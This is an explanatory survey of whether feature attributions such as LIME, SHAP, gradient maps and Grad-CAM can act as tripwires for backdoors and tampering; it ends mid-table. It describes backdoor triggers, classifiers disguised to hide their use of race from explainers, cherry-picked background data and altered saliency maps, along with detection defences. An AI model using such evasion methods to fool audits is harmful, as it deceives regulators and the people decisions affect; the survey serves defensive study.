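# Can feature attributions serve as tripwires for backdoors and tampering?

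## What feature attributions measure and what an alarm built on them must do

A feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each input feature contributed to one output of a machine learning model. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the attribution might give the applicant's debt a large negative score and their income a small positive one. The features are words in a text and pixels or patches in a photograph. For photographs, software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Most attribution methods are post-hoc explanations, meaning they work on an already trained model without changing it.

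Developers use attributions to debug models, and auditors use them to check what a model relies on. Security researchers have also tried to use them as tripwires, which are automatic checks that raise an alarm when a measured quantity leaves its expected range. They hope the attributions will look wrong when somebody has tampered with a model or an input sets off a hidden behaviour, even if the output looks normal.

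In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) write an explanation as g(f, x), where f is the model, x is the input and g is the explanation method. An attribution depends on all three, so a change in any of them can change the scores.

### Four ways to compute the scores

LIME is the easiest method to picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from one input and make many altered copies of it, deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of a photograph. They run the model on every copy and fit a simple linear model to the answers, with more weight on the copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. In symbols, LIME searches for the linear model g that minimises

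Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original x grows, and σ sets how fast. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result short enough to read.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. If the model is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear fit. Greying out patches also cannot reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, since the tone is a property of the whole image.

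SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Let v(S) be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the group S. With n features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

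φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and s is the number of features in S. The difference on the right is what feature i adds to the group. The factorials weight the groups so that the total equals the average over all orders in which the features could arrive.

Suppose a credit model has two features, income and debt. Its score is 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone and 0.9 with both. Income raises the score by 0.3 if it is added first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and by 0.6 if it is added second (from 0.3 to 0.9), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Debt raises the score by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two Shapley values sum to 0.7, which is the difference between the final score of 0.9 and the starting score of 0.2,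 which Lundberg and Lee call the base value.

Their main theorem has three conditions: the contributions add up, absent features get zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet all three.

Most models cannot take an input with blanks in it, so SHAP has to fill in the features it treats as absent. It commonly takes values from background data, a set of reference examples, and averages the model's output over them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stresses that different background data define different Shapley values. An exact calculation also needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups per feature, which is 524,288 for 20 features, so SHAP software generally works from a sample of groups. One popular version, Kernel SHAP,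 is in effect LIME's regression with the weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

This can be done faster for neural networks because their output is a (mostly) differentiable function of the input. One backward pass gives the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) use the gradient to form a local linear approximation. For an image I near a given image I₀, the score of a class is roughly w·I + b, where w is the gradient at I₀. They rank pixels by the size of the elements of w, taking the largest size across the three colour channels at each pixel of a colour image.

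The plain gradient has a known defect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it is the only thing that moved the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, chooses a neutral baseline x′ (for images, a black picture) and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

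IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the path length, 2, gives the feature an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. Integrated gradients always sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness.

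Shapley values have a very similar property, yet the two methods can disagree even when nothing is wrong with the model or either calculation. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients credit the first input with the whole change, because that input limits the output all along the path. The Shapley calculation gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective". An alarm therefore cannot use scores from one method as the reference for scores from another.

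Grad-CAM, the last of the four, works at a coarser scale. Late in a convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, sits a stack of feature maps, each a small grid recording where in the picture some visual pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the class score over each map, which gives every map k a weight αₖ. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

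heat map = ReLU( Σ αₖ Aₖ )

Here Aₖ is the k-th map, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result shows only evidence in favour of the class. For two networks widely used at the time, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels wide. Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which matters to anyone who wants to check every input.

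An accuracy test checks a model's outputs only on the test examples, whereas all these attribution methods also depend on its behaviour elsewhere. Gradients depend on how the output changes just around an input, and LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients depend on outputs at altered or blended inputs, many of which no user would ever submit. Two models can therefore agree on every test example and have different attributions, so attributions could reveal a change that the outputs conceal. However, whoever controls the model can also manipulate its attributions by changing its behaviour in those untested regions, with little loss of accuracy.

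### Backdoors, tampering and three adversaries

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which can be a pattern, a word or some other property of the input. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a sticker, in one case a yellow Post-it note. The backdoored networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. The backdoor also survived when Gu and colleagues partly retrained a network to recognise Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

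In their threat model, ordinary testing misses the backdoor. A customer outsources training and accepts the model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target. The attacker needs a model that meets the target and behaves differently from an honestly trained model only on inputs with the trigger. Since the customer does not know the trigger, the validation set almost certainly lacks it, and the model passes.

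Tampering is a broader category that covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights, code or explanation pipeline. It includes inserting a backdoor into somebody else's model, and also secretly replacing a lending model with one that relies more heavily on postcodes, which involves no trigger. A backdoor that the original supplier built in is not tampering in this sense, because it involves no later change, so comparing the model with version one will not reveal it.

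*A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, sorts attacks on explanations by whether the adversary controls the input, the model or the explanation pipeline. An alarm may face any of the three. An adversary who controls the input can add a trigger to it, or can alter a scan so that the highlighted region moves while the diagnosis stays the same. An adversary who controls the model can change its weights so that its attributions look innocent. An adversary who controls the explanation pipeline can leave the input and the model alone and instead change the code that computes the scores, or choose background data that produces the desired scores.

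An attacker can combine these powers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that a backdoor attack usually requires control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. The worst combination for a tripwire is what Baniecki and Biecek call "full disguise", in which a trigger changes the model's prediction while the explanation stays close to what a clean model would have produced.

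Pachl and colleagues observe that most published attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. Insiders and suppliers are more likely than outsiders to have that knowledge, and they are also the people in a position to plant a backdoor. The assumption is therefore only limited reassurance that such adversaries are rare.

### Two alarms

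People who propose attributions as tripwires have two different devices in mind. The first examines a single input. It compares the input's attribution with what is normal for inputs of that kind, and it can in principle stop a decision before anyone acts on it. On an ordinary stop sign, one would expect the heat map to cover the octagon and the lettering. If nearly all the weight falls on a small yellow square, something is wrong. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a device of this kind, built to catch attacks confined to one patch of an image.

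The other kind of alarm compares attributions across time or between versions of a model. For example, a bank could average the absolute SHAP value of each feature over a month's applications and compare the averages with the previous month's. A change in these averages is called attribution drift. This alarm suits the lending model with the new weight on postcodes, because each decision may look normal on its own.

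Monitoring average attributions for drift works poorly for rare triggers. If one application in 10,000 carries a trigger that shifts a feature's score by 0.8, the monthly average moves by only 0.00008, which nobody would notice. The average can also drift because the applicants have changed, even when the model hasn't. An operator can rule out that explanation by running the old and new versions of the model on the same fixed set of inputs. But ordinary inputs don't activate a backdoor, so the comparison can reveal one only if it changes the model's attributions on ordinary inputs too.

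### Reference, distance, threshold

Either alarm needs a reference for what is normal. An alarm for single inputs could use attributions for inputs known to be clean, computed on the same model with the same method and settings. An alarm for versions uses an earlier model that the operator trusts. If the backdoor was already there when the operator recorded the reference, the reference is contaminated.

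The next step is to measure the distance between two attributions. Hwang and colleagues use three measures. Euclidean distance compares the raw scores. Top-k Jaccard distance compares which k features rank highest, ignoring their order. Rank-biased overlap compares the two rankings as a whole, giving the most weight to the top.

The choice of distance matters a good deal. In the credit model, if the attributions for income and debt move from (0.36, 0.34) to (0.34, 0.36), the Euclidean distance is only about 0.03, but the top-1 distance takes its largest possible value because the most important feature has changed. A move from (0.45, 0.25) to (0.65, 0.05) is ten times larger in Euclidean distance, but its top-1 distance is zero because income is still the most important feature. An operator has to decide in advance which of these moves should count as suspicious.

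The threshold is the distance at which the alarm goes off. It cannot be zero, because SHAP scores can vary between runs on the same model and input. The detection rate is the share of bad cases in which the alarm goes off, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it does. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either.

Because the threshold is adjustable, researchers often report a single figure that covers all thresholds, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two good ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the bad case scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC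 of 0.98 or more across types of backdoor in language models, using a method that attributes behaviour to trusted data instead of input features.

Even an AUROC of 0.98 doesn't determine how many false alarms an operator must accept to catch attacks. A detector has exactly that AUROC if 2% of harmless inputs score above every bad one and the other 98% score below. To catch even one bad input, its operator must accept a false alarm rate of 2%, or about 2,000 false alarms a day at 100,000 inputs a day. Another detector with the same AUROC might catch most attacks with hardly any false alarms.

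The problem is worse when triggers are rare. If 10 of the 100,000 inputs carry a trigger, an alarm with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate will go off about 1,010 times a day, and fewer than ten of those alarms will be real. A tripwire for rare events therefore needs either a false alarm rate far below what would be considered excellent in most classification tasks or an easy way to check each alarm.

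The hardest requirement for an alarm is to work against an adaptive adversary, who knows which check is used and prepares the model or the input to evade it. Detection methods in machine learning have a poor record against such adversaries. NIST recounts that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), and that Florian Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. A check can be useful without being unbeatable, but evading it should force the attacker to accept a significant drawback, such as a less reliable trigger, a more conspicuous one, or a loss of accuracy that ordinary testing would detect.

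### Why attributions looked promising

Part of the hope came from cases where explanations exposed faults that accuracy had hidden. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. It scored only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%.

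In another experiment, they deliberately trained a poor classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, stood in snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The effect is large for such a small group. But the students knew what a wolf looks like, whereas a tripwire has to detect the problem automatically. The model also hadn't been designed to hide its reliance on snow.

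A separate argument applies to deliberate attacks. A trigger that works on any image has to outweigh whatever else the image contains. If the attribution scores sum to the output, as Shapley values do, and a trigger raises the model's score for "speed limit" from 0.1 to 0.9, the attributions must account for the extra 0.8, which would naturally go to the trigger. Chou and colleagues say their system "turns a weakness of a model into a strength" because the network's susceptibility to a small patch reveals the patch.

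Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) extended the idea from single inputs to whole models in *NeuronInspect*. They expected the explanation heat maps of a backdoored network to differ measurably from those of a clean one, and scored the maps on how sparse, smooth and persistent they were. They reported that this detected backdoors better than Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that tries to reconstruct the trigger, in tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs.

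The argument has a gap, though, because the total of the scores doesn't determine where they fall, and a trigger need not be a compact patch. NIST describes triggers spread across an entire image, and cites work by Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless one assumes something about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. An alarm that looks for one dominant region in a heat map relies on much the same assumption, so an attacker who knows about the alarm has a strong reason to settle for a weaker or more diffuse trigger.

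## A classifier that hid its use of race from LIME and SHAP

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP mostly attributed the decisions to harmless features. In their scenario, a supplier wants approval to use a discriminatory model for bail, parole or credit decisions. The regulator can send the model inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside, so relies on LIME or SHAP to learn what the decisions depend on.

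### Questions about people who don't exist

Both methods query the model on altered copies of a case, and many of those copies resemble nothing in the real data. On tables of numbers, LIME can add random noise to every feature, which may produce a defendant with a negative number of previous offences. SHAP keeps some features and fills in the rest from background data, whether or not the combination makes sense. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a dataset with the size and price of houses. If SHAP keeps the size of a large house and takes the price from other records, many copies pair a large house with the price of a small one.

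When Slack and colleagues plotted real records and LIME's synthetic copies of them in two dimensions, the two groups were visibly separated. Software can learn to tell them apart. The disguised classifiers used such a detector to apply the discriminatory rule to inputs that looked real and a harmless rule to inputs that looked synthetic, so LIME and SHAP described the harmless rule. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's title compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engine software recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test.

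Even a model with zero test error can have Shapley values far from those of the true function, as Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*.

The unrealistic copies let SHAP distinguish the use of race from the use of a correlated feature, so they may not be a design error. Suppose that everyone in the north of a town belongs to group A and everyone in the south to group B. If one lender's model approves all northerners and another's approves all members of group A, the two models agree on every resident. They differ only on inputs that match no resident, such as a member of group B who lives in the north. But a dishonest supplier can make a model give any output on such inputs without reducing its accuracy.

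### Three datasets and one or two decoys

Slack and colleagues ran their experiment on three standard datasets. COMPAS holds the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, including their scores for risk of reoffending from a program used by some US courts. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The original classifier for each dataset used a sensitive feature as its only input: race for COMPAS, the racial make-up of the community for Communities and Crime, and gender for German Credit.

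The disguised version classified the synthetic copies with a rule based on a decoy feature unrelated to the sensitive one. For the first two datasets, the decoys were random values added to the records. For German Credit, the decoy was an existing feature, loan payments as a percentage of income. The results below come from the tenth of each dataset that Slack and colleagues held back for testing.

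| Dataset | Sensitive feature loses first place in LIME, one decoy | The same in SHAP, one decoy | The same in SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with the original classifier, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. For one COMPAS defendant, the coefficient of race went from −0.42 to 0.0 and the decoy's from 0.0 to 0.42. When there were two decoys, LIME ranked them as the top two features in nearly every case. SHAP did somewhat better, especially with two decoys. Its scores must add up to a fixed total, so it tends to spread that total over several features when no single one accounts for it.

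These percentages apply to individual cases, but a regulator would look at many. If race still ranks first in 16% of COMPAS cases, a regulator who draws ten explanations at random has an 83% chance of seeing at least one that ranks race first. With two decoys, race ranks first in 33% of cases, and the chance rises to 98%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja similarly argue that a few cases in which the deception fails would be enough to raise the alarm. The COMPAS classifier disguised against SHAP would therefore probably have failed an audit that treated any reliance on race as a violation. The one disguised against LIME would have passed, because race never ranked first in its explanations.

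### What the outputs gave away

The last column of the table shows that some outputs changed in the SHAP version. The disguised classifiers disagreed with the originals on 9% of the held-out COMPAS cases, 25% of the communities and 20% of the loan applicants, or roughly 55, 50 and 20 decisions. SHAP's copies keep some of the real values, so they are harder to recognise than LIME's, and the detector misclassified some real cases as copies. Anyone who had the original classifier could have detected the change by comparing outputs, without computing attributions.

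That alarm is less dependable than it looks. In the LIME version, the disguised classifiers agreed with the originals 100% of the time, so there was no disagreement to detect. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) reran the SHAP version in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. On Communities and Crime, they found 97% agreement with one decoy and 99% with two, far above the original 75%. Their figures for COMPAS and German Credit were close to the original ones.

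Comparing outputs also requires a trusted version of the model, which a bank that suspects tampering may have. Suppose somebody replaces the bank's innocent lending model with a discriminatory one and uses the innocent model's rule as the disguise. The attributions could stay much the same, so an alarm for attribution drift might not go off, even though a large share of the decisions on real applicants would change. Running the old and new versions on the same applications would reveal the swap. A regulator examining a supplier's first model has no trusted version to compare it with.

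Even so, the regulator could have caught these particular classifiers by tallying decisions by race, since the original COMPAS rule labels every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else. Attributions matter more when a gap between groups might have an acceptable cause. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes such an audit. The auditor finds that the model favours one group, the company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features, and the auditor uses SHAP to check that claim. A manipulated attribution does more harm here than one that merely fails to reveal a problem, since it serves as evidence that the model is fair.

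### Multiplying the two scores

One reply relies on LIME and SHAP failing in different circumstances. Slack and colleagues found that classifiers disguised against LIME did not deceive SHAP, and those disguised against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. They also varied the quality of the detector that separates real inputs from copies, measured by its F1 score. This score combines the share of copies the detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. LIME resisted the attack when the detector was weak but became very vulnerable above an F1 of 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and race was completely hidden from it only when the detector was very accurate.

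*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet et al., 2025) reproduced these COMPAS results almost exactly and then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the detector reached an F1 of about 0.75, and then declined gradually.

This is a modest gain. Chauhan and colleagues tested the product only against detectors built for LIME or for SHAP, and they say that not testing one built for SHLIME limits their result. The product is also zero whenever either score is zero. For the COMPAS defendant, LIME's score of 0.0 for race would cancel whatever SHAP found. Attackers can build detectors much more accurate than those the product withstood. In Carmichael and Scheirer's rerun, the detectors separated real cases from LIME's copies with 99% accuracy.

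### An alarm for the switch in behaviour

Carmichael and Scheirer try to detect the disguise itself. Their method, CAD-Detect, assumes that the auditor can only send queries but has collected some realistic records independently. The auditor first records the model's answers on these. For any further input, the method finds the 15 most similar records and checks whether the model's answer fits the answers it gave there. The score is

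s = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the distance to the neighbours with the same answer and d_other the distance to those with the other answer. If these distances are 1 and 3, the score is 0.75 and the answer looks normal. If they are 3 and 1, the score is 0.25 and the answer looks odd.

A disguised model gives many more odd outputs on the explainer's altered copies than on real records, because it follows a different rule on the copies. An undisguised model may also give odd outputs occasionally, so CAD-Detect compares the distribution of scores on the copies with the distribution on a set-aside sample of real records, and flags the model if the difference, Δ, exceeds a threshold. The method uses LIME and SHAP only to generate test inputs and ignores their attributions. Carmichael and Scheirer note that it can therefore expose a misbehaving model even if one doesn't trust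 the explanations.

They tested it on the same three datasets, with five disguised classifiers and three undisguised ones for each explanation method. With SHAP's copies, Δ was between −0.05 and 0.00 for the undisguised classifiers and between 0.12 and 0.25 for the disguised ones, so any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every disguise without a false alarm. With LIME's copies, Δ was between 0.07 and 0.11 for the undisguised classifiers and between 0.12 and 0.30 for the disguised ones, so only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 worked.

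The LIME margin is too small to rely on. Over ten repetitions, the undisguised COMPAS classifier had a Δ of 0.11 and the disguised ones for Communities and Crime had 0.12, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01. On COMPAS alone the gap runs from 0.11 to 0.30, so an auditor could do better with a separate threshold for each dataset, but setting one requires an undisguised model of the same kind.

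Three undisguised classifiers are also far too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and all the underlying rules were very simple. A complex model that nobody has tampered with may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and this experiment doesn't show how often CAD-Detect would wrongly flag such a model as disguised.

A companion method, CAD-Defend, is meant to repair the explanation. It discards copies on which the model's answer looks odd, generates new ones until it has enough, and then runs LIME or SHAP as usual. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the result by the rank correlation between the attributions and the features that the classifier used. For LIME on COMPAS with two decoys, the disguise had reduced this correlation from 0.31 to 0.10, and CAD-Defend restored it to 0.31. The repair was incomplete for LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where the sensitive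 feature ranked second more often but did not return to first place. CAD-Detect still detected the disguise in that case.

Both methods depend on the auditor having realistic records, which can be expensive to collect, though they don't need many. On COMPAS, the underlying detector worked nearly as well with 10% of the data. Both methods also need many queries, which cost money and may alert the supplier, so Carmichael and Scheirer advise auditors to send them slowly. They did not test a supplier who uses the disguise only some of the time. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) reports that a backdoored model without any such switch passed CAD-Detect.

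### More realistic copies

Another approach is to make the copies so realistic that a detector can't recognise them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the sampling in LIME and SHAP with generators that learn the distribution of the training data. They prepared adversaries for the ordinary sampling and for each of three generators, and tested every version of LIME and SHAP against all of them. The most important adversaries for judging a generator are an unprepared one, who expects the ordinary sampling, and a prepared one, who expects that generator. The test against the prepared one is more informative because it shows how the generator performs when the adversary adapts to it.

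Their best generator builds records from a collection of random decision trees. LIME with this generator ranked race first for every COMPAS case, against both adversaries. On German Credit, it ranked gender first in 100% of cases against the unprepared adversary and 92% against the prepared one. On Communities and Crime, it never ranked the sensitive feature first. That dataset has 100 features, many of which depend on one another (for example, the population shares of different groups must add up to 1). Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the adversary's detector captured these dependencies but the generator didn't.

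SHAP gained much less. With the tree-based generator, it ranked race first in 93% of COMPAS cases against the unprepared adversary, compared with 43% for ordinary SHAP. The figure fell to 20% against the adversary who had prepared for the generator, and on German Credit it fell from 28% to zero.

However, the prepared adversary applied its racist rule to fewer real defendants. Its detector could not easily distinguish the realistic copies from real defendants, so it often misclassified defendants as copies, and they got the harmless treatment. The adversary prepared for ordinary SHAP applied the racist rule to 80% of real COMPAS cases, and the one prepared for the tree-based generator to only 43%. For LIME, the share fell from 98% to 54%. A supplier would have to give up about half of the discrimination to hide it. About half of the decisions would instead follow an irrelevant decoy, which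 ought to show up in an accuracy test.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three generators, and the one based on a neural network generally did worse than the other two in LIME. Training a generator requires representative data, and they argue that the law should give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. An operator who switches to realistic sampling must also compute new reference attributions, at least for LIME, because the new scores differ considerably from the old ones even on models with no hidden behavior.

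Other researchers have tried to keep the queries close to real cases. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) introduced Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares a case with similar reference cases instead of the whole population. Averaged over ten runs, the disguise affected Neighbourhood SHAP less than it affected Kernel SHAP. CLIME, a variant of LIME, uses only copies that satisfy certain constraints. Carmichael and Scheirer note that an expert has to write these constraints by hand and that the data must be discrete.

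Realistic copies also make attributions less informative. In the divided town, the two lenders' models give the same output for every resident, so any method that queries the models only on existing residents must give them identical attributions. Suppose half the town lives in the north, and the first lender's model outputs 1 for northerners and 0 for southerners. For a northern applicant, ordinary SHAP correctly credits the district with 0.5 and the group with 0. A version that fills in only combinations that occur in the data credits each with 0.25, and it gives the same scores for the model of the lender who discriminates by group. Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of such versions, which can give two strongly correlated features similar scores even though the model uses only one.

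Their compromise, ManifoldShap, fills in features as ordinary SHAP does but ignores combinations outside the region of realistic data. They report that it withstands changes to the model outside that region and is less sensitive to correlations than earlier methods with the same protection. It still cannot distinguish the two lenders, because they give the same outputs within the region. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race or only a close proxy has to test it on some unrealistic inputs, which a model built to deceive can detect.

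### Choosing the background data

A company can also manipulate SHAP without changing the model. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the company supplies the sample of records from which the auditor computes SHAP values, and it selects genuine records that make the sensitive feature look unimportant. In 46 such attacks with samples of 200 records, that feature's score fell by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, and about 50% on Communities and Crime and a census dataset on income. The auditor's statistical tests, which compared the model's outputs on the sample with its outputs on the full data, consistently failed to detect the selection. CAD-Detect wouldn't help, because the model's behaviour hasn't changed. An auditor who draws the background data at random from the full records is much less exposed, because the company can't choose the records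 and a random sample tends to give a score close to the true one. But this requires access to the full records, which the company in this scenario refuses on privacy grounds.

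## Image saliency maps that change while the prediction does not

The classifiers that deceived LIME and SHAP treated unrealistic inputs differently from real ones. The simplest saliency map needs no unrealistic inputs because it uses the gradient at the photograph itself, but it is no safer from manipulation. Two models can give nearly the same outputs and still have very different gradients.

### Similar outputs, different slopes

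A model with a single input is enough to show this. Suppose the output is x, so the slope is 1 everywhere, and somebody adds a ripple:

f(x) = x + e · sin(x/e²)

where e is a small positive number. A sine lies between −1 and 1, so the ripple moves the output by at most e. The ripple's slope is (1/e) · cos(x/e²), which can be as large as 1/e. With e = 0.01, no output moves by more than 0.01, but the slope at x = 0 rises from 1 to 101. Making e smaller brings the outputs closer together and drives the slopes further apart.

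Someone who can change only the input can also exploit the ripple. Moving x from 0 to 0.000314 changes the output by about 0.0003 but changes the slope from 101 to −99.

Two models that gave exactly the same output on every input would have the same gradients. In practice, an operator compares outputs to limited precision and on a limited set of inputs, and either limit allows the gradients to differ.

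### Altered photographs

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) contains what Baniecki and Biecek believe is the first attack on attributions. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 256, which is hard to see. They required the predicted label to stay the same, and the network's confidence did not change significantly either.

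The maps changed a great deal. The network still classified one altered picture as a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted the cloud above the truck. The manipulation worked on all three methods tested: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network relative to a reference input. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate.

For comparison, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8 levels. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so an alarm that measured how far the map's centre had moved would react less to such noise than one that counted changes in the top pixels.

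They attribute part of the fragility to the number of inputs. In a simple model that depends on a weighted sum of pixel values, changing every value by ε in the worst direction moves the weighted sum by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. If the weight vector has length 1, that total can reach the square root of the number of inputs. This is about 55 for the 3,072 values in a picture from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and about 388 for the 150,528 values in a colour picture 224 pixels square. As this explanation predicts, the CIFAR-10 maps were more robust.

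Each map correctly describes how the network responds to inputs close to its own image, and those responses differ between two images that look the same. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can also choose the new map. For each of six attribution methods, they altered 100 random ImageNet pictures so that each picture's map resembled that of a different picture. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the map of a cat. The alterations were hardly perceptible, and the predicted class never changed. The median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. They got similar results on three other networks.

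### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this with geometry. The pictures that receive a given output form a surface in the space of all possible pictures, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. On a gently curved surface, a short step barely tilts the perpendicular. On a crumpled one, it can swing right round while the output stays constant. For two pictures p and q with the same output, they prove that

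‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

where h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature nearby, and d is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface. On a crumpled surface this route can be much longer than the straight line, so nearly identical pictures may have very different gradients. C depends on the network's weights.

The number β describes how sharply the network bends. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is unlimited. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU, and a smaller β makes it rounder. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with β near 1, and leave the network that makes the predictions unchanged. This recovered the original maps on their manipulated pictures. When they tested an attacker who knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed maps, the attacks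 worked much less well but were still possible.

SmoothGrad, an older method, has a similar effect because it averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. Averaging reduces the ripple's effect because the average slope over an interval is the change in output divided by the interval's width. The ripple can change the output by at most 0.02 between two points, so it adds at most 0.2 to the average slope over an interval of 0.1, compared with up to 100 to the slope at a single point.

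Softplus smoothing takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each. But the smoothed map describes a smoother network than the one making the decisions. With a small β, the gradient maps started to resemble those of other attribution methods, so an operator who adopts smoothing must compute new reference maps. The guarantee is also loose, because two vectors of length 1 never differ by more than 2. The bound is therefore informative only when β · C · d is below 2, and C can be very large in a deep network.

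### Altered models

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the attacker wrapped a classifier in a detector. Heo, Joo and Moon instead retrained existing image networks in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) so that their saliency maps changed for unaltered images. They tried to preserve overall accuracy, a weaker condition than preserving each prediction.

The table gives Heo and colleagues' results for networks retrained to manipulate Grad-CAM. Each cell shows the share of pictures on which the manipulation succeeded, by thresholds they chose, and the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The first three rows come from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The last row comes from 200 composite pictures, each containing an elephant and a fire engine, and gives a separate success rate for each object's map.

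| Intended change in the map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the edges of the picture | 89% (0.9) | 97% (1.9) | 82% (0.7) |
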